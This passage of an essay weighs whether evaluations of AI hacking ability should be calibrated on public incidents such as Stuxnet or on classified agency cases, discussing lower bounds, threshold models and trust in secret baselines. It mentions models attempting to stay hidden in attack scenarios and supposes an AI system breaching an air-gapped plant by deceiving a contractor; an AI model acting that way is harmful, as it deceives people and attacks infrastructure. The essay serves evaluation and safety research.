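The opposite position starts from Langner's view that forensic analysis can establish what attackers intended. He was writing about Stuxnet, long before anyone tested AI systems on hacking. The companies that now build AI tests from published incidents, such as Irregular, rely on much the same view in practice.

Outside analysts have a good record with the tools they obtained. They identified Stuxnet's target and the technique behind Flame's certificate, and leaks confirmed their high opinion of the developers of Regin and the Equation Group's tools. Their mistakes were mostly about who shared a tool or what it targeted. Leaks have revealed many operations they missed, but have not shown that a tool they ranked near the top was the work of amateurs.

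The need for classified cases also depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. Suppose hacking tasks range in difficulty from 1 to 10, the hardest public case is a 7, and the hardest secret one is a 9. If an AI system fails at 7, the evaluator can conclude that it is below what states have already done, without knowing about the 9. A system that succeeds at 7 has reached at least that level, which may be reason enough to add safeguards. The secret case matters only when a system succeeds at every public one and somebody asks whether it has caught up with the best agencies.

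Some developers' safety thresholds don't require such a ceiling. Jackson and colleagues list one from the AI company Magic that depends partly on whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Testers would need to know what that costs today, but not what the NSA can do. Jackson and colleagues also found that many thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. They propose Bayesian networks, which combine different kinds of evidence, quantify the uncertainty in each part, and update the estimate as new information arrives. Evaluators could include the secret ceiling as an uncertain quantity in such a model instead of waiting for somebody to reveal it.

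A test gives a reliable lower bound only on the abilities it requires. If a task based on Stuxnet supplies the plant's design, for example, passing it doesn't show that the AI system could have learned the design on its own.

The argument for the open record will also weaken as AI improves, because a test that every new model passes cannot show how far the models exceed it. Public cases are still hard enough to be useful, since even GPT-6 Astra often failed to complete whole scenarios or stay hidden. If models master both, evaluators will need either harder public tasks or someone who knows what the agencies can do.

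### Problems with a secret baseline

Agencies also have incomplete information. In its leaked driver list, the NSA marked as unknown a tool that probably belonged to another American agency. After Stuxnet spread around the world, one official told President Obama that the Israelis, who were partners in the operation, seemed to have modified the worm, and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity", according to D'Ascanio's extracts. These cases are a strong objection to the idea that any one agency knows where the top of the scale is. They are much weaker evidence that outsiders know as much as an agency does, since an agency with an incomplete view can still see several operations that the public has never heard of.

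A secret baseline is harder to check. American officials told the *Times* that Stuxnet had escaped from Natanz by accident. They said a programming error let it infect an engineer's computer, and it reached the internet when he took the computer out of the plant. Symantec's copies of Stuxnet suggest otherwise, because the infections it traced began at five other organisations. Langner lists the escape story as a common misconception about Stuxnet. Symantec's records are incomplete, so Stuxnet could also have escaped from Natanz, but that does not explain the infections analysts can trace.

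Outsiders could question the officials' version because they had the malware, but they could not check a number from a classified file in the same way. Officials may also have a reason to inflate it. According to ProPublica, members of the Obama administration said the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while other experts thought enrichment had recovered quickly. If the people who ran an operation also judge its success, an AI system might have to match an exaggerated standard before anyone called it dangerous.

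Secrecy still allows checking, because several people with clearances could review the same files and disagree with each other. But AI companies in other countries, academic researchers and the public would have to take the result on trust. That is a serious drawback when a score could delay a product or lead to new laws.

Classified files describe how people hack, and an AI system may hack differently. Irregular's difficulty grades, for example, poorly predicted which tasks the models would solve. A secret ranking by experienced NSA staff might fail in the same way, because it would reflect what is hard for a team of people with limited time. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by scoring whether the system achieved the attacker's goal, not how closely it followed the original method.

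That works well on a network the system can reach. It is less convincing for a plant with no internet connection, where the attackers reportedly needed someone to go inside. An AI system might find another way in, perhaps by deceiving a contractor, but no public case shows one doing so against a target like Natanz.

Classified access therefore seems more useful for checking a public scale than for building a secret one. A cleared reviewer could say whether the hardest tasks in an open test are far below what a state can do now, without explaining how they know. The joint design that CSIS recommends would allow this. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer's judgment, but they could still run the tasks and check the scores themselves.
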